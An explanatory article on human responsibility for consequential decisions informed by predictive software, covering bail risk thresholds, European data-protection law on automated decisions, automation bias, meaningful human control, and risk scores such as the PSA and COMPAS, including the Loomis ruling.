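# Human responsibility for consequential decisions informed by predictive systems

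## The rule that software predicts and people decide

Predictive systems are programs that estimate facts nobody yet knows for certain, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a child is in danger at home, or whether a building holds soldiers or a family. Courts, lenders, public agencies, AI companies and armed forces use them to inform consequential decisions, which are those that seriously affect someone's liberty, livelihood, safety or life. Most of these institutions say that the software predicts and a person decides. Software used under this rule is called decision support.

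Versions of the rule have been part of European law since the 1970s. It is hard to apply, largely because "decides" can mean anything from a morning's deliberation to one click on an "approve" button.

### From a number to a jail cell

After an arrest, a judge often has to settle whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. This is the bail decision. Suppose a program takes one defendant's record and returns a 20% chance that she will miss a court date. If the program is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 defendants with her score do miss one. Between that number and a locked door lie four steps:

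1. Prediction: the program estimates the 20% chance.
2. Recommendation: a rule or a person turns the estimate into advice, such as "release with a reminder by text message" or "detain".
3. Decision: the judge orders release or detention.
4. Execution: the jail lets her go or keeps her.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate the same four steps, though they present their terms as a working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy. Many institutions combine two or three of the steps, and usually lose the distinction between the first and the third.

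Somebody has to compare harms to decide whether a 20% chance of missing court is too high, because the prediction doesn't measure them. Suppose one missed court date does harm M, and holding one defendant until trial does harm D. Releasing a defendant whose chance of missing court is p does an average harm of p × M. Detaining her does harm D for certain, on the generous assumption that jail guarantees she appears and does no other good or harm. Detention is the lesser harm only if p × M is greater than D, or equivalently if p is greater than D/M. That ratio is the threshold, the level of predicted risk at which the court acts.

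A judge who considers a missed court date ten times as bad as the detention has a threshold of 10% and jails this defendant, whose risk is 20%. A judge who considers it twice as bad has a threshold of 50% and releases her. Someone who believes that weeks in jail do more damage than a missed date has a threshold above 100% and will never detain anybody on this ground alone. All three can accept the 20% estimate. The arithmetic is crude, partly because it treats every defendant's time in jail as equally harmful, but it shows that the threshold depends on a value judgement, which better data on missed court dates would not remove. The threshold also depends on the action. A text message costs almost nothing, so a 20% risk easily justifies sending one.

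If the judge's screen shows "high risk" instead of 20%, someone, perhaps a vendor's engineer or a county committee, chose the threshold for that label long before this defendant's arrest. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that what reaches the official's screen often rests on a chain of earlier steps and choices inside the system. The people who made those choices are not the ones the public thinks of as deciding.

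### Why keep a person at the decision step

Defenders of the rule give three reasons for it, often together, as though one person could satisfy them all.

One reason for this rule is that people have information the system lacks. The program counts a missed court date from two years ago against a defendant, but the judge learns that the defendant was in hospital that day. No designer can list all such facts beforehand, so a person who can notice them is valuable.

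A long-standing objection is that formulas often predict better than people, even people with more information. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared how well a formula and university counsellors predicted the first-quarter grades of 162 freshmen. The formula used only high-school rank and an aptitude score, while the counsellors also had interviews, personality tests and their own impressions. The formula was slightly more accurate. The counsellors used their extra information poorly and gave rank and aptitude even more weight than the actual grades warranted. Many later comparisons in other fields have had the same result. So if a judge lowers the software's 20% to 10% because the defendant seems sincere, the new figure may well be less accurate. But Sarbin tested only prediction, so his result has no bearing on whether a 20% risk is too high. Nor is it a reason to ignore the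 hospital record, a specific fact that the software never had.

Another reason is that someone has to answer for the result. A defendant can appeal against a judge's order, a newspaper can criticise it, and in some places voters can remove the judge. A program can't justify its actions or be sanctioned for them. This argument holds even if the software makes fewer errors than any judge.

The remaining reason is respect for the person affected, who has an interest in taking part in a decision about her own life and in having someone hear her before it is final. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave goes further in *Minding the machine* (2000), suggesting that a machine's judgement may by itself insult a person's integrity and dignity, at least where she had no reason to expect one. He offers this as arguable, and it is the most contestable of the claims here, since some defendants would presumably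 prefer a consistent machine to an irritable magistrate.

Each reason calls for something different from the human:

- To supply missing facts, the person needs time, the case file, and a fair idea of what the software has already counted. Otherwise she will count the old missed date twice.
- To answer for the result, she needs authority over the outcome and enough understanding to give reasons for it in public. She does not need to out-predict the software.
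- To show respect, she has to listen before the order is final, and be capable of changing her mind.

A human may be involved in a decision to improve it, to deal with the person affected, or to answer for it publicly, and can serve one of these purposes without the others. An analyst who discovers that a defendant's missed court date was a clerical error improves the decision, but the defendant never meets him and the public has never heard of him. A judge who signs the order in forty seconds puts a name on it and does little else. In Bygrave's banking example, a customer offered a loan by an automated service has no complaint about how she was treated, because she is unaware that the program ignored details of her life that would have earned her a larger loan on better terms. Anyone told that "a human makes the decision" ought to ask which of these purposes the human serves.

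### Where the rule came from

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed that users thought it was intelligent. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* gave an early philosophical statement of the rule. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces the central passage, in which Weizenbaum concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but insists that they "ought not be given such tasks". He allows that they might reach correct results, but thinks they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

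This means that greater accuracy can't rebut Weizenbaum, though it would answer a critic who says only that bail software errs too often. The Social Science Research Council's short summary of his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which a programmer can in principle write down, while choosing comes from judgement. What he called choosing is close to what the four steps above call decision. His argument is weak in relying on wisdom, which computers lacked and nobody knew how to give them. He wrote "now" twice in that sentence, so a reader could take his conclusion as permanent or as one that lapses if someone finds a way to make computers wise.

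French legislators addressed the same problem at about the same time, in more exact terms. Under Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of the French data law of 1978, an administrative or private decision that involves a judgement of human behaviour may not be based solely on an automated profile of the person, and a court decision of this kind may not be based on one at all. The difference in the French wording is the single word *seul* ("sole"). On a literal reading, and assuming that a risk score counts as a profile, a French judge could not base a detention order on the 20%, even after weighing it carefully, whereas a bank could use a similar score as long as something else also counted. Article 3 added a right for people to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results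 are used against them.

The stricter rule for courts lasted. In April 2018, a National Assembly committee adopted *Amendement N° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which restated both halves for a new data protection bill.

The European Union adopted only the weaker half of the French law, without a stricter rule for courts. Bygrave traces Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive back to that law. The article required member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or other significant effects on her and rests solely on automated processing meant to evaluate her, for instance her performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. A state could comply by giving people a chance to object instead of banning such decisions, and where nobody objected the decision could go ahead. The article's second paragraph, which Better Regulation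 reproduces, also allowed fully automated decisions about contracts if the customer got the contract she had asked for or if suitable safeguards protected her. By Bygrave's reading, an organisation facing a successful objection had to review its criteria critically but was free to keep them.

The European Commission gave its reasons while the directive was still in draft, and they match two of the three above. In 1990, when it proposed the forerunner of this article, the Commission argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them, and that they lose their influence when an institution judges them on their "data shadow" alone. In its amended proposal of 1992, it also feared that an official would give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, which has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and end up "abdicating his own responsibilities".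 In neither case did the Commission argue that computers make more mistakes than officials.

The scope of Article 15 then depended on the word "solely". Bygrave points out that a fully strict reading would leave the article with nothing to cover, because people write the programs and so no decision is ever wholly automatic. He proposed treating a decision as solely automated if no person actively exercises real influence on its outcome, including when the decision carries an official's name but no official actively assessed it. The decision of the judge with forty seconds may therefore count as solely automated, even though she signs it. Because Article 12 gave people a right to know the logic of such decisions, he also concluded that the organisation has to understand that logic itself and keep documents that set out at least which categories of data it uses and what part they play. Article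 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which succeeded Article 15, still depends on the same word, and judges have since had to decide what it means for credit scores.

### In the loop, on the loop

Engineers and military planners say a human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if it acts unless a person stops it. In the bail case, a court with a human in the loop holds or frees no one on a score until the judge signs. With a human on the loop, the system might release every defendant below 20% an hour after booking unless an officer intervenes. If the human does nothing because she is busy, asleep or unsure, a defendant below 20% stays in custody under the first arrangement and is released under the second.

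The rule that software predicts and people decide describes an order of events. It leaves open whether the person understands the case, has time to consider it, or can reject the prediction without being penalized.

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's output. The judge can't override a 20% estimate alone, since either order is consistent with it. She can only override a recommendation, which again requires someone to have set a threshold. Override rates are also hard to interpret. If judges depart from the advice in 3% of cases, the advice may be excellent, or the judges may have stopped thinking about it.

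The EDPS lists reasons why officials hesitate to override software even when they have the formal power to do so. They may fear the consequences if the software turns out to have been right, or feel unqualified to challenge its output. Some reviewers have no power to override it at all. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

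Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists each assessed mammograms from a set of 50, with a classification suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were affected too. The group was small, and radiologists' work differs from judges'. Still, these were specialists working in their own field, and they could check the suggestion against the image. A bail judge has neither advantage, and has no equivalent of the image to check the score against, because the missed court date lies in the future.

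Explanations may make things worse, even though they are the obvious remedy. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS also reports, wrong antidepressant recommendations significantly worsened the clinicians' choices when accompanied by limited, easy-to-follow explanations. The explanations seem to have made the bad advice more persuasive.

The EDPS argues that if an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to an automated one, even if a person is formally responsible for the decision. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. The Commission had the same concern in 1992.

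### When nobody answers, and when the wrong person does

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the most influential account of how the demand that someone answer for the result can fail. In a 2004 article, he noted that we ordinarily hold people responsible for what a machine does because they can know and control how it will behave. He argued that this doesn't hold for machines that learn from experience, because their makers and operators can't, even in principle, fully predict what the machines will do later. It therefore seems unfair to blame those people, and blaming the machine makes no sense. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm that no person can fairly answer for. In his view, a society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

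How widely this applies is debatable. A bail program that adds up points from a fixed list does not learn during use, and anyone with the list can work out what it will do. If nobody answers for a bad detention in that case, the more likely cause is that the vendor, the county and the judge blame one another, which is an organisational failure that could be repaired. Even when a system does learn, somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine for the decision. Philosophical accounts of control address whether answering for that choice is enough to close the responsibility gap.

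An institution can also close the gap badly, by naming a human who was never really in control. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology. This can happen without anyone planning it, simply because the operator is the last person to touch the controls and the easiest to find.

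The operator's task is also often close to hopeless. The EDPS quotes Elish, who says that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute and that research finds such handoffs make human performance worse. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, was watching a television show on her phone. American crash investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time. They also found that Uber's design did not do enough to make sure she was supervising the car, or to limit the harm if she was not. Such cases are hard because the driver neglected her duty, but the company had also built its safety case on a person staying alert through hours in which she did not have to intervene.

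A bail judge with a crowded docket, a minute for each defendant and a "high risk" label on the screen has more power than that driver had, and a public duty to use it. But if someone she releases fails to appear or does something worse, her name is on the order, and it will be much harder to find out who set the threshold for that label.

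## What makes human control meaningful

A judge who signs a detention order in forty seconds takes part in the decision without really controlling it. Many people in the debate over autonomous weapons adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" to distinguish real control from mere involvement, but the phrase became widely used before there was much agreement about what it meant.

Much later work builds on the account of control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They begin with people who are in the loop but not in control. One person may press a button by reflex when a light comes on, with too little information to do anything else. Another may control one part of a process when the morally important part lies elsewhere. A third may misunderstand what the machine can do. All three help to cause the result, so being in control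 must involve more than helping to cause it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on an older debate about free will to explain what makes human control meaningful. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if the process in her that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic may agree that she ought to help someone in the street but be unable to leave the house. We excuse her because her fear would keep her inside even if she had a very strong reason to go. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons well, but the process isn't her own because somebody else put it there.

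Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn these ideas into two conditions. Control is meaningful only if both hold:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons were different, or the facts behind them were, its behaviour would be different too.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

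Tracking depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances, so a good record doesn't prove it. One image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies labelled new photographs correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking doesn't require perfection, but someone has to decide how reliable a system must be for a given use, and that is a value judgement much like setting the bail threshold.

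The definition requires the system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law even when its passenger is in a hurry. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable because she does.

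Reasons also differ in how close they are to the act. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) adopt a distinction from earlier work on driving between proximal reasons, such as the need to brake now, and distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can brake and merge flawlessly but still drive in a way that goes against that plan.

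Drunk driving is a familiar example of tracing. The driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to an airline pilot whose plane has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before he relies on the cockpit, he should check, or have someone check, that it will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips this and later finds that it won't, he is responsible. If he did his part but an engineer or inspector didn't, the responsibility traces to them. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks needlessly hard.

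Tracing requires a single person to understand both the machine's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its users will handle the moral decisions, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Each group has one kind of understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap because nobody has both. This requirement is strict, and it may be hard to find anyone in a large organisation who meets it.

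### A doctor approves a ranking

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank 30 patients in its emergency department by their predicted risk of getting worse. Nurses don't call any patients until a doctor approves the ranking. The patient in 19th place has mild chest pain and a normal pulse. According to her notes, she takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart and can prevent the racing pulse that would otherwise be a warning. The system uses pulse but not medication.

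If the doctor has ten minutes and the notes, she can see that the patient takes a beta blocker and move her from 19th to third. The doctor and software together then track a reason that the software alone missed, because the patient would have stayed 19th if the notes had not listed the drug. The doctor also knows that the patient's family may hold her responsible, which meets one of the two requirements of tracing. But the time and notes don't help her understand the software. Unless someone has told her that it ignores medication, she may assume that the ranking already accounts for the drug and leave the patient in 19th place.

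If the doctor has only thirty seconds and a list of names, she would approve the same order whatever the notes contained, so she adds nothing to tracking. But if a committee of senior doctors chose what the software predicts and tested it properly, the ranking still responds to their reasons for most patients, though not for this one. On this theory, a system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when the person on duty controls nothing. Tracing then has to lead to someone else, perhaps the committee's chair, provided that he knows about the missing medication data and accepts that he will answer for it. Some responsibility may also trace back to the doctor if she agreed to the thirty-second arrangement knowing that she couldn't check anything, but very little does if the hospital imposed it over her objections.

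The hospital's log would look the same under either arrangement on most nights. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to insert a few altered cases and see whether the doctor's decisions changed.

### Four properties to design for

These ideas do not specify what an engineer should build. Calvert (2025) writes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the concept still lacks explicit guidelines and that attempts to provide them have diverged. One of the more developed attempts is *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), by a group of 13 that includes van den Hoven. The group brainstormed ways to satisfy tracking and tracing and sorted the results into four properties, which they illustrate with an automated car and a hiring system that scores video interviews by candidates' facial expressions, word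 choice and tone of voice.

1. A moral operating domain. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive itself. Designers should also specify where a system ought to operate and which values it has to respect there. In hiring, the employer's wish to reduce discrimination may conflict with the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves, and the designers have to deal with that openly.
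2. Compatible representations. People and software need working models of the task, and of each other's limits, that fit together. If a driver believes the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is steering. An employer, an applicant and a scoring program likewise need to mean the same thing by "teamwork".
3. Ability and authority that match responsibility. The people who answer for the system need the power to change what it does, and the skill, information and time to use that power.
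4. Links between the system's actions and human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally significant choice about the system should know at the time that she is responsible for it. Starting from any outcome, an investigator should be able to find the human choices that led to it, which means that someone has to log them.

The third property amounts to a simple ordering, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems:

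responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should answer only for what she has the authority to decide, and should have authority only over what she is able to do. A manager who can reject any candidate but just signs off on the software's recommendations has plenty of authority but little ability, because she doesn't really engage with the candidates. The doctor with thirty seconds is in the same position. Her hospital could give her more time and better information, or it could stop holding her responsible. If it does neither, she becomes the moral crumple zone described in the previous section.

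The fourth property is relevant to the bail judge's problem, that nobody can easily find out who set the threshold for "high risk". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this property is stricter than tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a responsible person exist, whereas the fourth property also requires that people be able to find that person.

These properties came from brainstorming and two imagined scenarios, so they are design proposals rather than findings. Most attempts to measure anything like them concern cars. Calvert describes a score for how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) experimentally compares two ways of sharing control between driver and car, and relates drivers' sense of control to objective measures. Both kinds of measurement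 are needed because drivers can feel in control when they are not.

### Limiting what the machine may decide

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) offers a rival view that starts with the decisions people hand over to machines. He thinks other writers have concentrated too much on the features of the machine and the position of the human. On his account, people stay in control by keeping certain decisions away from machines whose workings nobody understands.

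His example is software that labels a photograph. It might make three kinds of decision:

- Descriptive: the picture shows a man and a black bag, indoors.
- Thick evaluative: the man is "suspicious" or "dangerous". Such words describe and judge at the same time.
- Thin evaluative: the man is "bad". This judges him and says almost nothing else about him.

Robbins would allow only descriptive outputs. The software may report that someone is alone and loitering, and a human then decides whether that is suspicious. If an opaque program labels someone suspicious, it also determines which facts count as suspicious, and nobody can examine them. A man could be labelled suspicious because he is black. He may then have to deal with the police, and learn that the neighbourhood doesn't want people who look like him. When the software only describes, people can check whether the description is accurate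 and ask whoever draws the conclusion to defend it.

At first sight, this works well for the bail score. "A 20% chance of missing a court date" describes a possible event. "High risk" is thick because it adds that the chance is bad enough to worry about. "Ought to be in jail" is close to a thin judgement. Robbins's rule would therefore let the software report the number and leave the label to people, which is roughly the difference between making a prediction and setting a threshold.

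Robbins wants outputs that people can verify, as anyone can check the photograph for a black bag. The 20% describes many defendants like her, so nobody can verify it by looking at her alone. Officials can check it only for defendants whom a judge released, since the others had no chance to miss their court dates. The number also depends on value judgments. Someone decided to predict missed court dates, and to count a date missed because of a morning in hospital the same as one missed in an attempt to flee. Even "loitering", which Robbins treats as a description, usually implies that the person has no good reason to be there.

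The rule can also forbid too much. If a county committee decides in public that "high risk" means a chance above 20%, and the software applies the label accordingly, banning the label would achieve little, because people chose the standard and can be asked about it. Robbins's best defence is that he is worried about a different case, in which a program has learned for itself, say from past detentions, whom to call high risk. That seems right, but it changes the rule to one about who set the standard and whether that person can explain it, which is close to what tracing requires. Replacing the label with a number also does not give a hurried judge more time.

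### Fewer options, less felt responsibility

Designers can restrict the human as well as the machine, so that an inattentive overseer has fewer ways to choose badly. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how an overseer's sense of responsibility changes when software removes her unsafe options.

They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after cleaning the data. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. During each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled that the human was now in charge. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. The AI removed the most unsuitable actions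 and always left the correct one.

On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were, how far they had caused the result, and how much they had understood. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of choices that avoided a crash in the first nine flights.

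Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had known less. These ratings did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six options. Participants with one option also chose faster and more accurately, but those with two or four were no more accurate than those with all six. Perhaps the AI had mostly removed actions that few participants would have picked anyway.

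Safety therefore improved at the same step that made people feel less responsible, when the options went from two to one. Faas and colleagues are somewhat encouraged, because designers can apparently remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a real choice remains. But in this task, removing bad options while leaving a real choice didn't improve safety. Faas and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and ask whether anyone should require human oversight where a safer design undermines the overseer's responsibility and the human adds nothing of value.

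People who lost their choice gave up some responsibility without passing it on to the system's developer, whose responsibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Whether the AI's share changed is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change while its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

All these ratings measure how responsible participants felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. None of the six actions on the last flight could have saved the drone, so participants with six options had no more power over that crash than participants with one, yet they felt more responsible. An unscrupulous designer could presumably produce the same feeling by adding a second button that does nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices, but their own study included one. Every participant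 could reject all the actions, but doing so couldn't fix anything, and hardly anyone did. (The paper's discussion reports 44 rejections in 2,800 decisions, but its figures for the four groups add up to 50.) The participants were also amateurs with nothing at stake, and professionals who can lose a licence may feel differently.

The conflict behind the experiment is still real. If the software is more accurate than the overseer, removing some of her options can prevent errors, but it also weakens the case for holding her responsible. She is needed only because real systems make mistakes, and she can't correct them if she has just one option.

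The last person in the chain probably shouldn't be expected to carry the responsibility. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer by default to the collision-avoidance system, which is acceptable if other people designed, tested and inspected it properly and accept that they will answer for it. Safety then conflicts with holding the pilot responsible, but those other people can still be held responsible.

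Baum and colleagues develop a similar answer for AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions on their own. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she had to approve every reply, the agent would be pointless, and a periodic summary would be too coarse to reflect what she cares about. So she sets out in advance the rules and values the agent must follow and the situations in which it must hand a message to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. She is answerable for its actions even when she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. The weakness of the scheme is that rules written in advance cover only what their author thought of, and nobody thought of the patient's beta blocker. Baum and colleagues discuss the risk that the scheme gives an illusion of control.

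### The person the decision is about

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually centres on whether the professional operating the system, such as a judge, doctor or caseworker, exercises sound judgement with the software's help. Ji wants researchers to examine also whether the person subject to that judgement has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

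The objection belongs to a broader argument about life-changing choices. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for a big, often irreversible decision that a person recognizes as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. Someone who drifts ends up in a new life through inertia or procedure. Ji argues that software that ranks careers or classifies a family's needs can make drifting look like opting. A person may have many options after the system has already settled which ones seem realistic. On this view, even a right to challenge the result comes late, because it usually lets her contest her score but not the goal the score serves.

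Much of that argument doesn't apply to a hospital queue or a bail hearing, where nobody is choosing anything, but the narrower complaint does. The patient may not know that a ranking exists, though she could have mentioned her medication in seconds if anyone had asked.

Defenders of the standard theory can reasonably reply that tracking leaves open whose reasons count, so designers can include the patient's. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly list applicants' control over their self-presentation among the relevant reasons, and point out that applicants who get no feedback can hardly represent themselves well. An appeal is also useless unless it reaches someone with the time and power to act on it, so the patient's influence depends partly on the doctor's.

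This answers only part of the objection. A hospital can take full account of a patient's interests without letting her speak, and neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to hear her. If respect is one reason for keeping a human at the decision step, a right to be heard must be a separate requirement. French legislators in the 1970s apparently saw this when they let people contest the reasoning used against them.

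### Whether to use the system at all

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that the most important judgement comes before the system has produced anything: whether to use it. They call a system opaque if people can't see how it gets from its inputs to its outputs, which they think is true of virtually every machine-learning system trained on large datasets. Other things being equal, they say, the default should be not to use one. Unless it clearly improves outcomes, streamlines a process or reduces the inputs needed, a person or a "deterministic" system should do the job. (The word is a little unfortunate. A neural network can give the same output for the same input every time and still be opaque.)

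The exceptions to this default rest on the idea that a person has a limited amount of judgement at any one time, and that tiredness and overload use it up. An opaque system is worth considering when a person would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for current and upcoming tasks. Wood and Rebera imagine a military commander who can cope with the current threats but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She should first look for simpler software or subordinates with time to spare. If she finds neither, she may give the opaque system a limited part of the work, such as sorting surveillance data. She shouldn't use the system if she doesn't understand it well enough to set sensible limits.

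The hospital could apply the same reasoning. On a quiet night the doctor can rank 30 patients herself. After a bus crash, the software's ranking may free her attention for the patients who need it most. But if the hospital then uses the saved time to give each doctor twice as many patients, she will again have only thirty seconds for each one, too little to exercise the judgement the software was supposed to protect.

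One objection to the default is that people may know how well an opaque system performs without knowing how it works. A hospital might have results for thousands of past patients that show how often the ranking is wrong. It may know far less about how often its own exhausted doctors are wrong, and their reasoning is not especially transparent either. If the ranking saves lives, more patients will die while the hospital waits for someone to understand it.

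Wood and Rebera can accept most of this. Their default applies only when other things are equal, and they think people can get to know an opaque system through its behaviour, as a skilled handler knows an animal. They still place the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. The wolf classifier is a good reason to keep that burden, since its record was excellent on images that didn't include a husky in the snow. But the burden as they state it is light, because a buyer can meet it by claiming that a product will streamline a process, and almost any buyer can claim that. The default would be stronger if that claim alone weren't enough.

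They also rely heavily on the character of the person who decides. A tired commander has to assess how impaired her judgement is while relying on that same judgement, and they accept that her superiors may have to withhold a system from someone who can't do this reliably. In a hospital or a court, the person on duty may not get to choose whether to use the system. A committee may have bought the software years earlier, and a judge who distrusts its score can ignore it but can't reverse the purchase.

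## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Many real judges use risk scores when deciding bail, like the judge in the earlier sections. By 2019, more than 60% of Americans lived in places that used risk scores in criminal cases before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Bail is also one of the few areas where researchers have run a randomized trial of how a score affects human decisions.

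### How a score reaches the judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures, adds up points based on nine facts about a defendant's criminal record, current charge and age. It does not use race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime.

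The published table for scoring the risk of missed court dates uses four factors. A pending charge adds one point, a prior conviction adds one, and a missed date more than two years old adds one. One missed date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. The program converts the total, which runs from 0 to 7, to the 1-to-6 scale. The score does not include the reason a person missed a date, such as being in hospital that morning.

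A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local officials such as judges, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendation for each combination of scores. Two counties can therefore give the same defendant identical scores but opposite recommendations. Choosing the recommendations is another way of setting the threshold, but here a known group of people sets it.

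In Dane County, Wisconsin, an official called a commissioner runs the first hearing after an arrest. The commissioner can release the defendant on a "signature bond", which costs nothing, or impose cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit before being released. During the trial described below, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the scores and the recommendation in half of the hearings. The commissioner also had other information about the case, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that she could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

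COMPAS, a commercial product that many American courts have used at sentencing, is harder to inspect because its developer, formerly called Northpointe, treats the weights as a trade secret. It draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and gives three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

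### What the Wisconsin court allowed

COMPAS was at issue in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, but his plea agreement let the judge consider the shooting charges. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment with high scores on all three risk scales, and a reminder not to use the scores to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison.

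The judge ruled out probation. He cited the seriousness of the crime, and said that Loomis's history and the risk assessment suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis asked to be resentenced, arguing that using the score violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the secret formula, because the score described a group of people instead of him, and because it took gender into account.

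He lost on all three points. The court reasoned that he could at least check the 21 answers about his record in the report (12 previous arrests, for example) and argue that the score was wrong. It thought that group data could help a judge reach an individual sentence if she weighed it with everything else. On gender, it accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, so that a tool which ignored the difference would misclassify both. But it attached conditions:

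- A judge may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- A score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can safely live in the community under supervision.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- Any report containing the score must carry written warnings.

The warnings had to state that the formula was secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that studies had questioned whether the tool disproportionately labels minority offenders as high risk. They also had to mention that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers had built it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

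These conditions aren't entirely consistent. The court lists steering low-risk offenders away from prison as a proper use of the score, but that is surely a decision about whether they go to prison. Perhaps the court meant that a judge may use a low score in a defendant's favor but may not use a high one against him. It never says so, though, and Loomis's judge had mentioned a high score when he ruled out probation.

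Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider a score, meaning observe and weigh it, but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it.

### Could anyone detect a breach?

The main evidence about how much the score influenced Loomis's judge came from the judge himself. At a later hearing he said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" if nobody had mentioned the score, which had only reinforced what he already thought. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may well have been right, but people are poor at recognising what has influenced them, and a judge whose sentence is being challenged has an obvious motive to play down anything that might make it unlawful.

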